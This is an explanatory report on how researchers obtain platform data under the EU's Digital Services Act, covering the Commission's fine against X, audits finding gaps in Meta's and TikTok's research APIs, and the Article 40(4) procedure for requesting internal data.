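### How the maker responded

The researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, which the paper doesn't name, only after they had finished their analysis. They took no money from it and signed no confidentiality agreement that limited what they could report. But they depended on the hospital and could not publish its patients' records, so they released their code and an artificial dataset instead.

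Results from one hospital might not hold elsewhere, but the algorithm's maker checked these on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers suggested keeping the rest of the model but predicting a combination of health and cost. This change cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They then began an unpaid collaboration with the maker to develop a better version. When the paper appeared in October 2019, the goal was to add the improvements to the product in a future round of development.

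## X: from free data to a European fine

For years, Twitter gave researchers data, so they didn't need volunteers or access requests to study it. The company had run an open API since 2006, and in 2021 it added a free version for academics, which thousands of them used. Each could download up to 10 million posts a month from any period in the site's history, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025).

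Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. In spring 2023 the company closed the academic API. It said that it was "looking at new ways to continue serving this community" and that academics could meanwhile use the same tiers as businesses.

| Access | Price per month | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Academic API, until spring 2023 | Free | 10 million |
| Basic | $100 | 10,000 |
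| Pro | $5,000 | 1 million |
| Enterprise | From $42,000 | Agreed case by case |

The volume of data academics had received free would have cost $50,000 a month at the Pro rate. The Basic allowance is tiny compared with the several hundred million posts users publish every day, and one researcher told the Commission it was enough only for "a skeleton of research". Researchers halted or cancelled more than a hundred projects between April and November 2023. Those who later regained access could not fully fill the gap in their data, because fake accounts and false claims often disappear within weeks.

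### The suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, had published reports that hate speech was spreading on the platform under Musk. In July 2023 X sued CCDH in a federal court in California. X alleged that the group had scraped the site in breach of X's terms, and had used somebody else's login to get data from Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media posts. X wanted compensation for losing advertisers.

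Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the CCDH for its speech. The losses X claimed came from what the group had published, not from the scraping. The ruling therefore gave researchers no general right to scrape. A company that could show harm from the scraping itself, such as overloaded servers, would have a stronger claim. X appealed.

The suit made other researchers wary of X. Two of them told the Commission they feared X was using its data application form, which asked about "indirect" funding, to find out who pays for research on the company.

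### The first fine under the Digital Services Act

Article 40(12), the DSA's rule on publicly visible data, began to apply to X on 28 August 2023. For the first ten weeks, X offered researchers only the paid tiers and a general email address. It later told the Commission that researchers could have requested free access at that address. X had not advertised this option, and nobody had requested it.

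X opened an application form on 9 November 2023, after the Commission sent it questions. The Commission began formal proceedings that December and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the DSA. It addressed the decision to Musk personally and to three of his companies. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) puts the share for researcher access at €40 million. The rest was for X's paid blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and for its archive of adverts.

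Faults in X's advert archive also hampered research. A French institute searched the archive for adverts that a sample of users had seen and found only 58% of them, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). People also had to wait three minutes and 20 seconds for X's software to produce each report, even an empty one.

The Commission identified four failings in X's handling of researcher access: X defined eligible research too narrowly, handled applications badly, gave successful applicants too little data and banned scraping.

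By 8 May 2024 X had approved 12 applications and rejected 243, a 4.7% acceptance rate. Many of the applications may have been poor, so the low rate alone doesn't prove that X broke the law. The Commission therefore examined how X had made its decisions. Three employees assessed the applications part-time, and X gave no sign that any of them knew the research field. They approved nobody before 26 January 2024. Most rejections were standard text, sent from an address that X did not monitor for replies. Some applicants waited more than a month for an answer. In its defence, X said that it had told every rejected applicant which condition they had not met, and that the DSA does not require more detailed reasons.

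The Commission studied four rejections in depth. One concerned a large project that had already received data from other platforms under Article 40(12). X's staff had noted that the project seemed to be only about misinformation and not about a systemic risk in the EU. In another case, X's files contained no reasoning from before the refusal.

X objected that the Commission had picked these four cases because they looked flawed. Four hand-picked cases indeed cannot show how often X refused people wrongly. But X gave the same reason, that the research was not "solely" about systemic risks in the EU, in 123 of its 243 rejections. It also defended its narrow reading of "solely" when the Commission challenged it, so the dispute was mainly about what the law means.

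X's reading also influenced the projects it approved. One successful applicant told the Commission that he had designed his proposal on misinformation around elections to be "impossible for X to reject". X still asked him three times to confirm that he would not study misinformation more broadly.

Successful applicants got the Pro tier free for about six months. This let them download a tenth of what the academic API had allowed, and they learned of the limit only after X had approved them. X pointed out that one applicant had asked for just 250,000 posts a month, and that it had extended access for all four researchers who requested more time. According to Marsh and Seiling, the final decision found X in breach for limiting the volume of data, but not for limiting how long access lasted.

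### How the Commission read Article 40(12)

X's broadest defence was that nobody could enforce Article 40(12) yet, because the European Commission had not adopted detailed rules on data access. The Commission answered that those rules concern internal data under Article 40(4), and that the duty to share public data needs no further rules.

X also said it had to be cautious about privacy and trade secrets, since someone might pose as a researcher and pass data to a hostile government. But it sold the same data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, and in its rejection emails it invited applicants to look at the paid tiers. If X trusted its checks on paying customers, it could have applied similar ones to academics.

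The law does not mention a price. X argued that researchers often pay for data and can get grants to do so. The Commission held that "shall give" access means giving it free of charge, and that even if a fee were lawful, it could only cover costs. The grant X cited as an example would have paid for six weeks of the Pro tier. The Commission's first argument relies heavily on the two words "shall give", and a court might reject it. The point about costs is stronger, because a fee that most eligible researchers can't afford defeats the purpose of the rule.

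X required applicants to name an organisation. It inferred from Article 40(12)'s mention of researchers at non-profit bodies that lawmakers had meant to exclude people without an affiliation. This is hard to reconcile with the text, which covers researchers "including those affiliated" to such bodies. Lawmakers did require an affiliation in Article 40(4), so they could have done the same in Article 40(12). The Commission ruled that X could not reject people merely for lacking an affiliation.

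X had also turned down at least two applicants because they worked outside the EU. It argued that the DSA covers services offered to people in the EU, and that sending data abroad creates privacy risks. The Commission replied that the research must concern risks in the EU but the researcher can live anywhere. If personal data leave the EU, X has to make sure the transfer complies with the GDPR.

The disagreement over systemic risk most affects what researchers can study. Article 40(12) covers people who use the data "solely for performing research that contributes to" understanding systemic risks in the EU. X took this to mean every use of the data must directly and exclusively serve that purpose. It also wanted researchers studying misinformation to show a link to its own algorithms or other systems. The Commission read "solely" as a ban on other uses, such as training a commercial AI model.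 The research need only contribute to understanding a risk, and the DSA's definition includes risks that arise from how people use a service.

Suppose a researcher wants to collect posts about elections around the world to learn how propagandists might target an election in the EU. The posts about other countries would disqualify her under X's reading, and her focus on propagandists instead of X's ranking system might too. She qualifies under the Commission's reading. Marsh and Seiling point out that it is still unclear whether everything she later produces from the data must also serve the study of risks in the EU.

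Finally, X's terms banned scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without its written consent. X argued that scrapers strain its servers, threaten users' privacy and cost it sales of API access. It added that no researcher had ever asked for permission. But researchers cannot use the API to see how a user's actions change their feed, and they need an independent sample to check whether it leaves posts out. One researcher told the Commission that ethics boards were unlikely to approve a project that broke a platform's terms.

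The Commission decided that a contract term that bans eligible researchers from scraping contradicts Article 40(12). Researchers don't have to ask permission first, according to Marsh and Seiling, because waiting for it could cause the "undue delay" that the law forbids. X may still block a scraper it detects, and the researcher would then have to prove that she is eligible. X's reasonable worries about overloaded servers and privacy apply mainly to unlimited scraping by anyone, which the Commission did not demand.

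### German courts and American politics

Some researchers went to court without waiting for the Commission. Before Germany's federal election of 23 February 2025, Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, asked a court there to make X hand over public data about the campaign. On 6 February, the court issued an urgent order in the non-profit's favour. X contested the order, and the dispute was still unresolved on election day.

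Researchers won a later case in February 2026, when Berlin's higher regional court ruled that X must give data on Hungary's April election to the same organisation (Tech Policy Press, March 2026). A national court can act faster than the Commission, which took two years over its case. But according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the EU's own courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can sue a platform for breaching the DSA.

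US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on American technology companies and the American people. Later in December 2025, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of promoting censorship. They included Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and Imran Ahmed, the head of the CCDH. Ahmed is a permanent US resident, and a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

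On 28 January 2026 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published a partly blacked-out copy of the Commission's decision, which it had obtained by subpoena, and presented it as a secret "censorship decision". The part on researcher access doesn't support that description, because it concerns who may collect posts that are already public and doesn't order X to remove any. Marsh and Seiling also dispute the committee's claim that researchers wanted X's internal data, since anyone could buy the same access.

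X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026. Such cases can be slow. Peers records that the court ruled only in October 2026 on a DSA case that the porn site Stripchat brought in 2024. A challenge does not by itself suspend the decision, so X still had to propose a remedy.

### The action plan

The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026. X promised to improve and speed up its screening, provide data for free, and stop banning eligible researchers from scraping public data. An outside auditor will then check the changes, and X must follow any recommendations.

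In its opinion of 15 June, the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had found the proposed changes partially adequate but the audit measures, and therefore the plan as a whole, insufficient. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says only that the Commission then "clarified several points" for X to consider.

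Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) explain in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that the audit matters because X promised access to "appropriate volumes of data", but nobody has defined what is appropriate. An auditor could confirm that X has a form, charges no fee and has rewritten its terms, even if the API still leaves out much of what users see. Bekavac and Palmieri found such omissions in Meta's and TikTok's research tools. They want the auditor to compare the API's output with posts that appear in real feeds. They also note that X hired a different auditor after an earlier one criticised its compliance with the DSA.

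X will no longer treat scraping by eligible researchers as a breach of contract, but it has not promised to stop blocking their software. The new terms do little for a researcher whose program X blocks after an hour.

X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan. The audit that follows will be the first formal test of the results, so as of early December 2026 the approval is based on what X has promised. If X fails to comply, the Commission can impose further fines.

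### What X's published code can show

Article 40(12) does not require X to publish its ranking code, but X chose to do so, first in March 2023. Musk said then that anyone would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer published an audit of the version X released in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines.

The auditors worked backwards from the finished feed, tracing each decision to the code and data that produced it. At each step they checked whether the current system could reach that code. X had left parts of its 2023 system in the release, and those parts refer to 36 settings that the release no longer defines. Without the check, the auditors would have mistaken these missing settings for gaps in the live system.

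They did find 13 real gaps, where working code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish. One gap is the ranking weights. The gaps affect what the audit could establish about two politically sensitive matters.

X's published code no longer shows whether people can buy reach. If an author had a paid blue checkmark, the 2023 code multiplied their posts' scores by four for followers and by two for everyone else. In the 2025 version, those boosts are gone or are in code that no longer runs. But the system still passes an author's checkmark status to the ranking model, which X has not published, so paying may raise a post's score, lower it or make no difference.

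The other is the role of Grok, X's own language model. When X turns this part of the system on, Grok attaches 13 kinds of information to each post, including whether it is spam, is low quality, or leans left or right. The release shows that posts labelled as spam can drop out of the feed, but not how Grok identifies spam. According to a comment in the code, the political label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. They also found code that can record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user received. It is off by default, and outsiders cannot tell whether X has turned it on.

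Musk's claim therefore does not hold for this release. Readers can learn which mechanisms exist, but not how strongly each one acts or whether X uses it. They also can't confirm that the published code matches what runs on X's servers. The audit did not cover the rewritten system that X published in January 2026.

The audit is more useful as a guide to what researchers should ask for. For example, X could test whether a checkmark increases a post's reach by scoring the same posts twice, once with the author marked as a subscriber and once without. Vetted researchers could request the results under Article 40(4).

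## What Meta's and TikTok's research tools leave out

Meta and TikTok run research APIs, their main way of complying with Article 40(12), the DSA's rule on public data. Approved researchers can search a huge collection of public posts and see how many views each one got. But in tests, these tools have omitted posts that ordinary users could see, and TikTok's view counts were far too low in spring 2024.

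### Getting access

Meta's Content Library replaced CrowdTangle, which the company bought in 2016 and closed in August 2024. CrowdTangle let journalists, charities and academics follow public pages, groups and well-known accounts on Facebook and Instagram almost in real time. They could see which posts were attracting the most likes, comments and shares, and download the results. CrowdTangle showed view counts only for videos. The Content Library also shows them for other posts, but only researchers at universities and non-profit organisations can apply for access, which excludes most newspapers.

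The Secure Data Access Center (CASD), a French body, reviews the applications, according to Meta. Approved researchers can search the library on a website. To run their own programs on the data, they need the API, which works only in a secure environment run by Meta or the University of Michigan. SOMAR, the university's social media archive, requires each team member to apply, accept the terms and complete training separately. Researchers can download some posts from the website, mainly those by widely known figures, but none from the API. They must apply again if their project changes substantially, according to Meta's *Get access*.

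TikTok opened its API to American universities in February 2023 and to European ones that August, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Academics can query the API from their own computers. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues explain in *TikTok's Research API* (2025) that researchers outside universities have to use a secure environment, where TikTok can monitor their work and its staff check large queries before releasing the results.

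| Limit | Meta Content Library | TikTok Research API |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,000 a week | 1,000 a day |
| Records | 500,000 a week, plus 500,000 comments | 100,000 a day |
| Delay before new posts appear | Up to four days if the account is new | Up to 48 hours |

On TikTok, a team of up to ten people shares one daily allowance, according to TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Both companies' contracts restrict what researchers may do with the data. Meta forbids them to link it to other datasets without written approval, and TikTok forbids them to combine it with outside information about individual users. Researchers must also delete posts that have disappeared from the platform. Meta sends them lists of such posts, and TikTok tells them to refresh their data at least every 30 days. This protects people who regret something they posted, but it also means that a researcher who has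 collected a propaganda campaign's posts must delete them once the platform removes the campaign.

### Two simulated users and two elections

In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer compared what the tools returned with what the platforms showed users. They ran one sockpuppet account on Instagram from July to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and one on TikTok in January and February 2025, around Germany's federal election.

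Each of the two accounts followed political accounts from the country holding the election. A program scrolled through Instagram's Explore feed or TikTok's For You feed, pausing for up to ten seconds between posts. A language model rated each post's relevance to the election, and the program liked the relevant ones so that the platform would recommend more. The program saved everything the platform sent to the browser, including data that never appeared on the screen. It collected more than 4,000 posts in over 200 hours. Both feeds recommend only posts from public accounts, so Bekavac and Mayer counted all the posts as public.

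Between March and June 2025, the researchers requested the same posts through the official tools. This was easy on TikTok, because each video's web address contains an ID number that the API accepts. The Content Library replaces Instagram's ID numbers with its own to protect privacy, and it can't look up a post by its address. So the researchers uploaded a list of account addresses to see which accounts the library included, then searched those accounts for each post's caption within a range of dates. They had to check 114 posts by hand, because 79 had no caption and 35 shared a caption with another post.

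Bekavac and Mayer report that researchers could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. They divide the losses into missing posts, missing information about posts, and limits that make the data hard to use.

### Missing posts

Meta leaves out Instagram accounts with few followers, although the Explore feed often recommends them. It has lowered the threshold twice.

| Minimum followers | Introduced | Recorded Instagram posts below the threshold |
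|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before the audit | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2.47% |

Bekavac and Mayer calculated these percentages from follower counts, without counting failed searches. The threshold was already 1,000 followers when they searched the library in spring 2025. It should have excluded only 11.45% of the posts, yet they report an overall loss of about half. Deletions and other exclusions may explain the difference, or the overall figure may reflect the old rule. Either way, Meta has since eliminated most of the loss caused by follower counts.

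TikTok has no such threshold but excludes users under 18, who had made 0.64% of the recorded posts. Most of the quarter of TikTok posts missing from the API were probably no longer visible to anyone, since 23.3% of the recorded posts had been deleted or were otherwise unavailable on the platform itself by 4 March 2025. The audit is therefore weak evidence that TikTok's API withholds posts that are still public.

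Neither tool includes live broadcasts or Instagram Stories, which normally disappear after 24 hours. The sockpuppets didn't record these either, so the audit cannot show what share of people's viewing they make up.

### Missing information and tight limits

The tools also return less information about each post than the platforms send to a user's browser. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 data fields, the Content Library's API returned 100, and the Content Library's website showed 14. Bekavac and Mayer cite a July 2023 comparison by other researchers in which TikTok's API returned 32 fields and its website returned 186.

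Such counts are a crude measure, since many fields may only control how the browser draws a button. But a few of the missing Instagram fields could matter a great deal. Judging by their names, they may record the result of a moderation review, whether Instagram discourages sharing, and how it detected AI-generated content. Meta does not document them, so this is a guess. The TikTok comparison is also out of date, because TikTok has added fields several times since.

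Meta's limit of 1,000 queries a week is too low for a researcher to look up separately every post that one daily user sees. Each sockpuppet saw 200 to 300 posts a day, or 1,400 to 2,100 a week. Comments are even harder to collect. The most discussed post in the audit had about 3.2 million, which would take seven weeks to collect under Meta's limit.

Bekavac and Mayer think TikTok's limits would also restrict researchers to a few users' feeds a day. That seems too pessimistic, because researchers can ask for 100 videos in one request. If every request worked properly, the daily allowance would cover about 400 such feeds.

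One account per platform can show that posts were missing, but not how much of other users' feeds would be missing. Both accounts belonged to fictional adult men in Switzerland who were interested in politics. Platforms may remove more political posts during elections. A study of teenagers would lose far more posts to TikTok's age rule.

The audit may have broken the companies' terms. Both ban automated collection outside their official tools, and Bekavac and Mayer had to link research data to posts they collected independently. They argue that nobody could otherwise check whether the tools are complete.

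### How removed posts distort an estimate

Platforms remove harmful posts on purpose, which lowers the proportion of harmful posts in the data researchers can download. Random deletions would make the dataset smaller without changing that proportion. Suppose users saw 1,000 posts, of which 100 were harmful. If the platform removed only some of the harmful posts and a researcher downloaded the remaining posts a month later, less than 10% of them would be harmful.

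| | Harmful posts | Other posts | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users saw | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Left after half the harmful posts and a fifth of the others disappear | 50 | 720 | 6.5% |
| Left after 90% of the harmful posts and a fifth of the others disappear | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |

In general, if h is the true share of harmful posts, s is the proportion of them that survive and t is the proportion of other posts that survive, the researcher will measure

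h × s / (h × s + (1 − h) × t)

This equals h only if s and t are equal. The error also changes with the platform's moderation. A researcher who compared the last two rows might conclude that the second platform was much safer, although users of both had seen 100 harmful posts. The second platform would be safer if it had removed the posts before many people saw them, but the surviving posts don't show when the others disappeared.

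Dividing each count by its survival rate would correct the estimate, but the researcher would need to know those rates, and the tools don't show why a post is missing. One way to estimate the rates is to record posts as they appear, as the sockpuppets did.

In the TikTok data, 53.57% of the political posts were still online on 4 March 2025, compared with 79.15% of the others. The instructions for classifying these posts were to judge how favourably each one presented the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, so the difference may not apply to political posts in general. The figures also don't show who removed the missing posts. Depending on the date of the check, 32.5% to 42.0% of the posts that vanished had received more than 100,000 plays.

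### Wrong counts and unexplained gaps on TikTok

Before the European elections of June 2024, Philipp Darius of the Hertie School in Berlin and his colleagues used TikTok's API to collect videos by about 400 political parties. *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* (Darius, 2024) reports that some figures looked wrong, so the team used a scraper to check them against TikTok's website. The API's view and share counts were far too low, and its comment counts included the number of times people had saved a video. A study that used these data to measure the parties' reach would have badly underestimated it.

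TikTok had repaired the view and share counts by July 2024. Darius advised anyone who had collected data between March and July to collect it again, and asked TikTok to warn its users. TikTok's public changelog mentions neither the fault nor the repair, though TikTok says the changelog is not exhaustive.

Entrena-Serrano and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit AI Forensics, provide better evidence than the sockpuppet audit does on whether the API omits public videos. They started with about 260,000 videos from people who had donated their TikTok records. The API at first returned nothing for 70,239 of them, so the researchers tried again and scraped TikTok to see which videos were still public.

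| What happened to the 70,239 videos | Share |
|---|---|
| API returned them after repeated attempts | 18% |
| Deleted or private | 36% |
| Public, but from Canada or marked as adverts | About 25% |
| Public, with no known reason for the gap | 21% |

About one in eight of all the donated videos was therefore public but unavailable through the API. TikTok's documentation says the API excludes Canadian videos, but the researchers found no stated reason for leaving out adverts. The missing videos also included 32 of TikTok's own, among them its chief executive's response to a bill to ban the app in the US.

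Some failures depended on how the researchers requested the videos. If a batch of 100 included one that was no longer public, the API sometimes also left out videos that were still public. Requesting videos one at a time avoided this, but at 1,000 requests a day, checking the whole list would have taken about 64 days. In a separate test, Entrena-Serrano and colleagues requested ten random videos from each of 339 creators whose videos had appeared in TikTok's German feed. They could retrieve all ten for 69.3% of the creators, and none for five creators, including the British newspaper The Sun.

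Researchers who search TikTok by topic can't check whether the results are complete, because nobody outside the company has the full set of matching videos. In *WhichTok?*, Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026) tracked the same users, keywords and hashtags for a month with the official API and two scraping tools. The tools agreed well on a named user's recent videos. For keywords and hashtags such as "vaccine", the API and scraping returned very different sets, which covered different periods and levels of popularity. Jeon and colleagues could not determine which was closer to the full set.

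The API still has advantages. *Harnessing big data hindered by bias* (Bai and Gu, 2026) compared it with manual collection and a commercial analytics service, using 6,373 videos by 14 creators. The API found more videos than either alternative and returned eight kinds of information that neither offered. But it supplied transcripts for only about 10% of the content, and more often for American men, so a study based on those transcripts would over-represent them.

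TikTok has continued to make corrections. In February 2026 it changed the system "to ensure comprehensive coverage of all public video content", including videos that it keeps out of the For You feed. The wording implies that the API had missed at least some of these. This would matter to anyone studying harmful content, because a platform may stop recommending a video it considers unsuitable without removing it. In May 2026 TikTok added a separate count of how often users had saved a video. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues collected their data before these changes, so some of the gaps they found may have closed.

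### The Commission's cases

On 24 October 2025, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It objected to burdensome procedures and tools that left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The companies can see the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If it confirms the findings, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

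Meta denied breaking the law. According to DW's *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations* (2025), the company said it had changed its data access tools since the DSA came into force and was confident that they met the legal requirements. Less than three weeks after the findings, it lowered the follower threshold from 1,000 to 100.

TikTok said it was reviewing the findings, but argued that loosening its data safeguards could bring the DSA into conflict with the GDPR, and asked regulators how to reconcile the two laws, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The laws do conflict for some data. Someone who deletes a video can reasonably object to researchers keeping a copy, and there are good reasons to protect minors. But privacy law does not explain why the API returned the wrong view counts for political parties or left out TikTok's own announcements.

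Neither case has led to a final decision on researcher access. When the Commission later accepted TikTok's commitments on its advert archive, it said it was still investigating data access, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. On 30 November 2026 it made commitments by Meta legally binding, but these cover how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions, and the wider investigation of Meta remains open. One unresolved issue, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), is that outsiders have no effective tool for monitoring elections in real time, which many used to do with CrowdTangle.

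## The European right to request internal platform data

Under Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers can ask a regulator to order a company to hand over internal records that its research API leaves out. The law dates from 2022, but researchers could not use this provision until 28 October 2025, when the EU opened an application portal.

The European Commission's delegated regulation, which sets out the procedure, gives examples of the data researchers can request. These include exposure histories, A/B test results, the data a company uses to personalise recommendations, records of who is connected to whom, advertising prices and archives of moderated posts. A researcher could use the archives to work out what share of harmful posts had disappeared before she collected her data, and correct her estimate to account for them.

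### From catalogue to access

Each company must publish a *data catalogue* describing the data it holds, how it organises them and the conditions it proposes for researchers' access. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may request data it leaves out.

Researchers apply through the portal and need a separate application for each platform, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator. A team that wants to compare TikTok with Instagram has to apply twice. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the article, lists seven conditions that applicants must show they meet:

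1. They belong to a research organisation.
2. They are independent of commercial interests.
3. They disclose who funds the research.
4. They can keep the data secure and confidential, and protect personal data.
5. The research needs the data for the period requested, and the request is proportionate.
6. The research concerns systemic risks in the EU or the company's measures against them.
7. They will publish the results free of charge.

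A charity can count as a research organisation if it does scientific research to support a public-interest mission. Applicants can live outside the EU. Applicants with a relevant commercial interest do not meet the second condition, even if they declare it.

If the application succeeds, the coordinator in the company's home country sends the company a *reasoned request*, an order that specifies the data and the start date, end date, and conditions of access. The company can then ask for changes.

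| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application and send the reasoned request | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for the request to be amended | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Coordinator and company | 20 working days |
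| Complete the mediation | Coordinator and company | 40 working days |
| Give access | Company | The date in the request |

Tech Policy Press' *Time to deliver* puts the maximum wait at 175 working days, or close to nine months. That allows 80 days for the decision, 30 for the amendment and 65 for mediation. The wait could be longer because the coordinator can extend the 80-day period, for example if the data would leave the EU, as long as it explains the delay and sets a new date. Either side can also go to court.

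A company can ask for an amendment only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It may lack the data, for example, because they don't exist or because encryption prevents it from reading them. The company must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator then considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. Commercial interests may justify stricter conditions, but not an automatic refusal.

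Mediation gives the company another chance to negotiate, at its own expense. The coordinator can decline to take part, and its decision stands if the talks fail.

The coordinator also decides how researchers will access the data. The company may have to send them files, or they may have to work in a secure environment. The operator of a secure environment has to log who uses it and provide enough computing power for the project. Unless the reasoned request says otherwise, companies may not impose deletion schedules or restrict standard analytical software in ways that could hinder the research. This is a considerable improvement on the research APIs, where companies write such rules themselves.

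The coordinator publishes a summary of each reasoned request and the conditions of access on the portal. According to Coimisiún na Meán, researchers can't share the data with peer reviewers or with colleagues outside the application, or use them for another project. They must apply again to add a team member or extend their access. Someone who suspected an error in a published study would therefore have to request the same data and might wait months to check it.

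### Why most applications end in Ireland

Researchers may send an application to the coordinator in their own country, which gives an initial opinion, but the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. TikTok and most of the other very large services have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most cases.

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, expected so many applications that it encouraged researchers in the EU to apply to the regulator in their own country first. This may spare the Irish staff some preparatory work, but they still have to assess the whole application. They accept documents only in English or Irish, according to the regulator's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

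*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025) calls Ireland's position a potential bottleneck and urges governments to fund the coordinators properly and protect their independence. Concentrating the work in one office lets its staff learn from many similar requests. But if that office is slow or reads the conditions strictly, researchers cannot take their application to another country.

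Irish law also governs disputes. The Law Reform Commission's updated text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009* gives a refused applicant 14 days to ask for a review. A company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may have to appeal under the same act as soon as it receives the reasoned request, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. Matheson expects case law to develop quickly. An early ruling could affect researchers across Europe, because it would guide the regulator that handles most of the large platforms.

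If a company disobeys a reasoned request, the European Commission is ultimately responsible for enforcing it. Its fine against X shows that it will punish companies that fail to share public data, but that case took two years.

### A refused request for TikTok data

*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes one decision in detail. They and a colleague, a team of one legal scholar and two computer scientists from two Dutch universities, wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election. Paid influencers and political livestreams on TikTok seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost. The European Commission had opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks in December 2024.

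The team wanted to measure the risks of paying people to produce political content, check whether the payments were disclosed to viewers, and find out how TikTok and its users applied the platform's rules.

Some of the data they requested, such as videos with particular hashtags or from particular accounts, were public in principle but hard to get through TikTok's faulty API. They also asked for internal records: how people reshared videos outside TikTok, which content users had reported, and the company's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

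The team applied to the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened, and the coordinator passed the application to the Irish regulator. The regulator's refusal arrived on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. The team had failed five of the seven conditions.

The applicants' most avoidable failure was not proving their affiliation. All three worked at universities, but the documents they sent were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had assumed that Dutch administrative law would govern the process because they had applied in the Netherlands, but the Dutch coordinator's assessment was only a non-binding opinion.

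The other four failures were due to missing detail. The regulator wanted the researchers to explain more fully their independence from commercial interests, their security measures, and why they had requested these data for these periods. It also wanted a fuller account of which results they would publish and how they would protect personal data. Their security plans followed the standards they had used in successful grant applications, so the regulator evidently expected more than research funders do.

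By elimination, the team met the conditions on funding and systemic risk. The systemic risk condition matters because X had often used it to reject applications for public data. The Irish regulator seems to have accepted that paid political content during an election qualifies.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They conclude that an application is a legal procedure, unlike a grant proposal, and that a company could challenge the result in court. Researchers need help from their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, and few have easy access to all of them. If several universities take part, they also need contracts that settle who is liable for a data leak. Goanta and Iamnitchi urge others not to apply unprepared, because weak applications add to an already long queue.

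The researchers are a little hard on themselves, because the regulator's guidance on the criteria came out only around the time of the refusal. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported it the day after the refusal. Two of the team had also taken part in a European Research Council pilot that covered how Article 40 would work. If people with that preparation failed to meet five conditions, researchers new to the subject would probably have done no better.

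Still, this is a single early case, and the team filed partly to test the system. Their account lists the conditions the application failed but not the regulator's reasoning, so readers can't tell how close it came to meeting each one. A translated employment letter would have quickly fixed one problem, but it's less clear what would have convinced the regulator that the team needed the data.

### Forty-nine applications

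The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most sought data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features.

The coordinators had approved none of the 49 applications by 16 September, according to Bruns's notes on a keynote by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. More than 80 working days had passed since the May count, so the standard time limit had run out for all of them, though the coordinators can extend it.

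Refusals are only one possible explanation for the lack of approvals. Bruns also reports that the coordinators question researchers over several rounds before they consider approval, and Irish law lets the regulator demand more information before it decides. The sources behind these counts don't show how many of the 49 applications the coordinators had refused, how many they were still examining and how many the researchers had withdrawn. A low approval rate after a year of completed decisions would be better evidence of how the system works than the lack of approvals in its first eleven months.

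The delay also affects later applicants. The portal is supposed to show them which data earlier researchers obtained and on what conditions, but it can't until a coordinator issues the first reasoned request.

### Asking for data that outsiders have never seen

Even a well-prepared applicant usually doesn't know what data the company records, yet she must specify the data she needs and show that they are necessary and proportionate. Goanta, Iamnitchi and others, in a 2025 paper quoted by Seiling and colleagues, describe this as a "standoff" between researchers, who can't know what data a company holds, and the company, which expects them to be specific.

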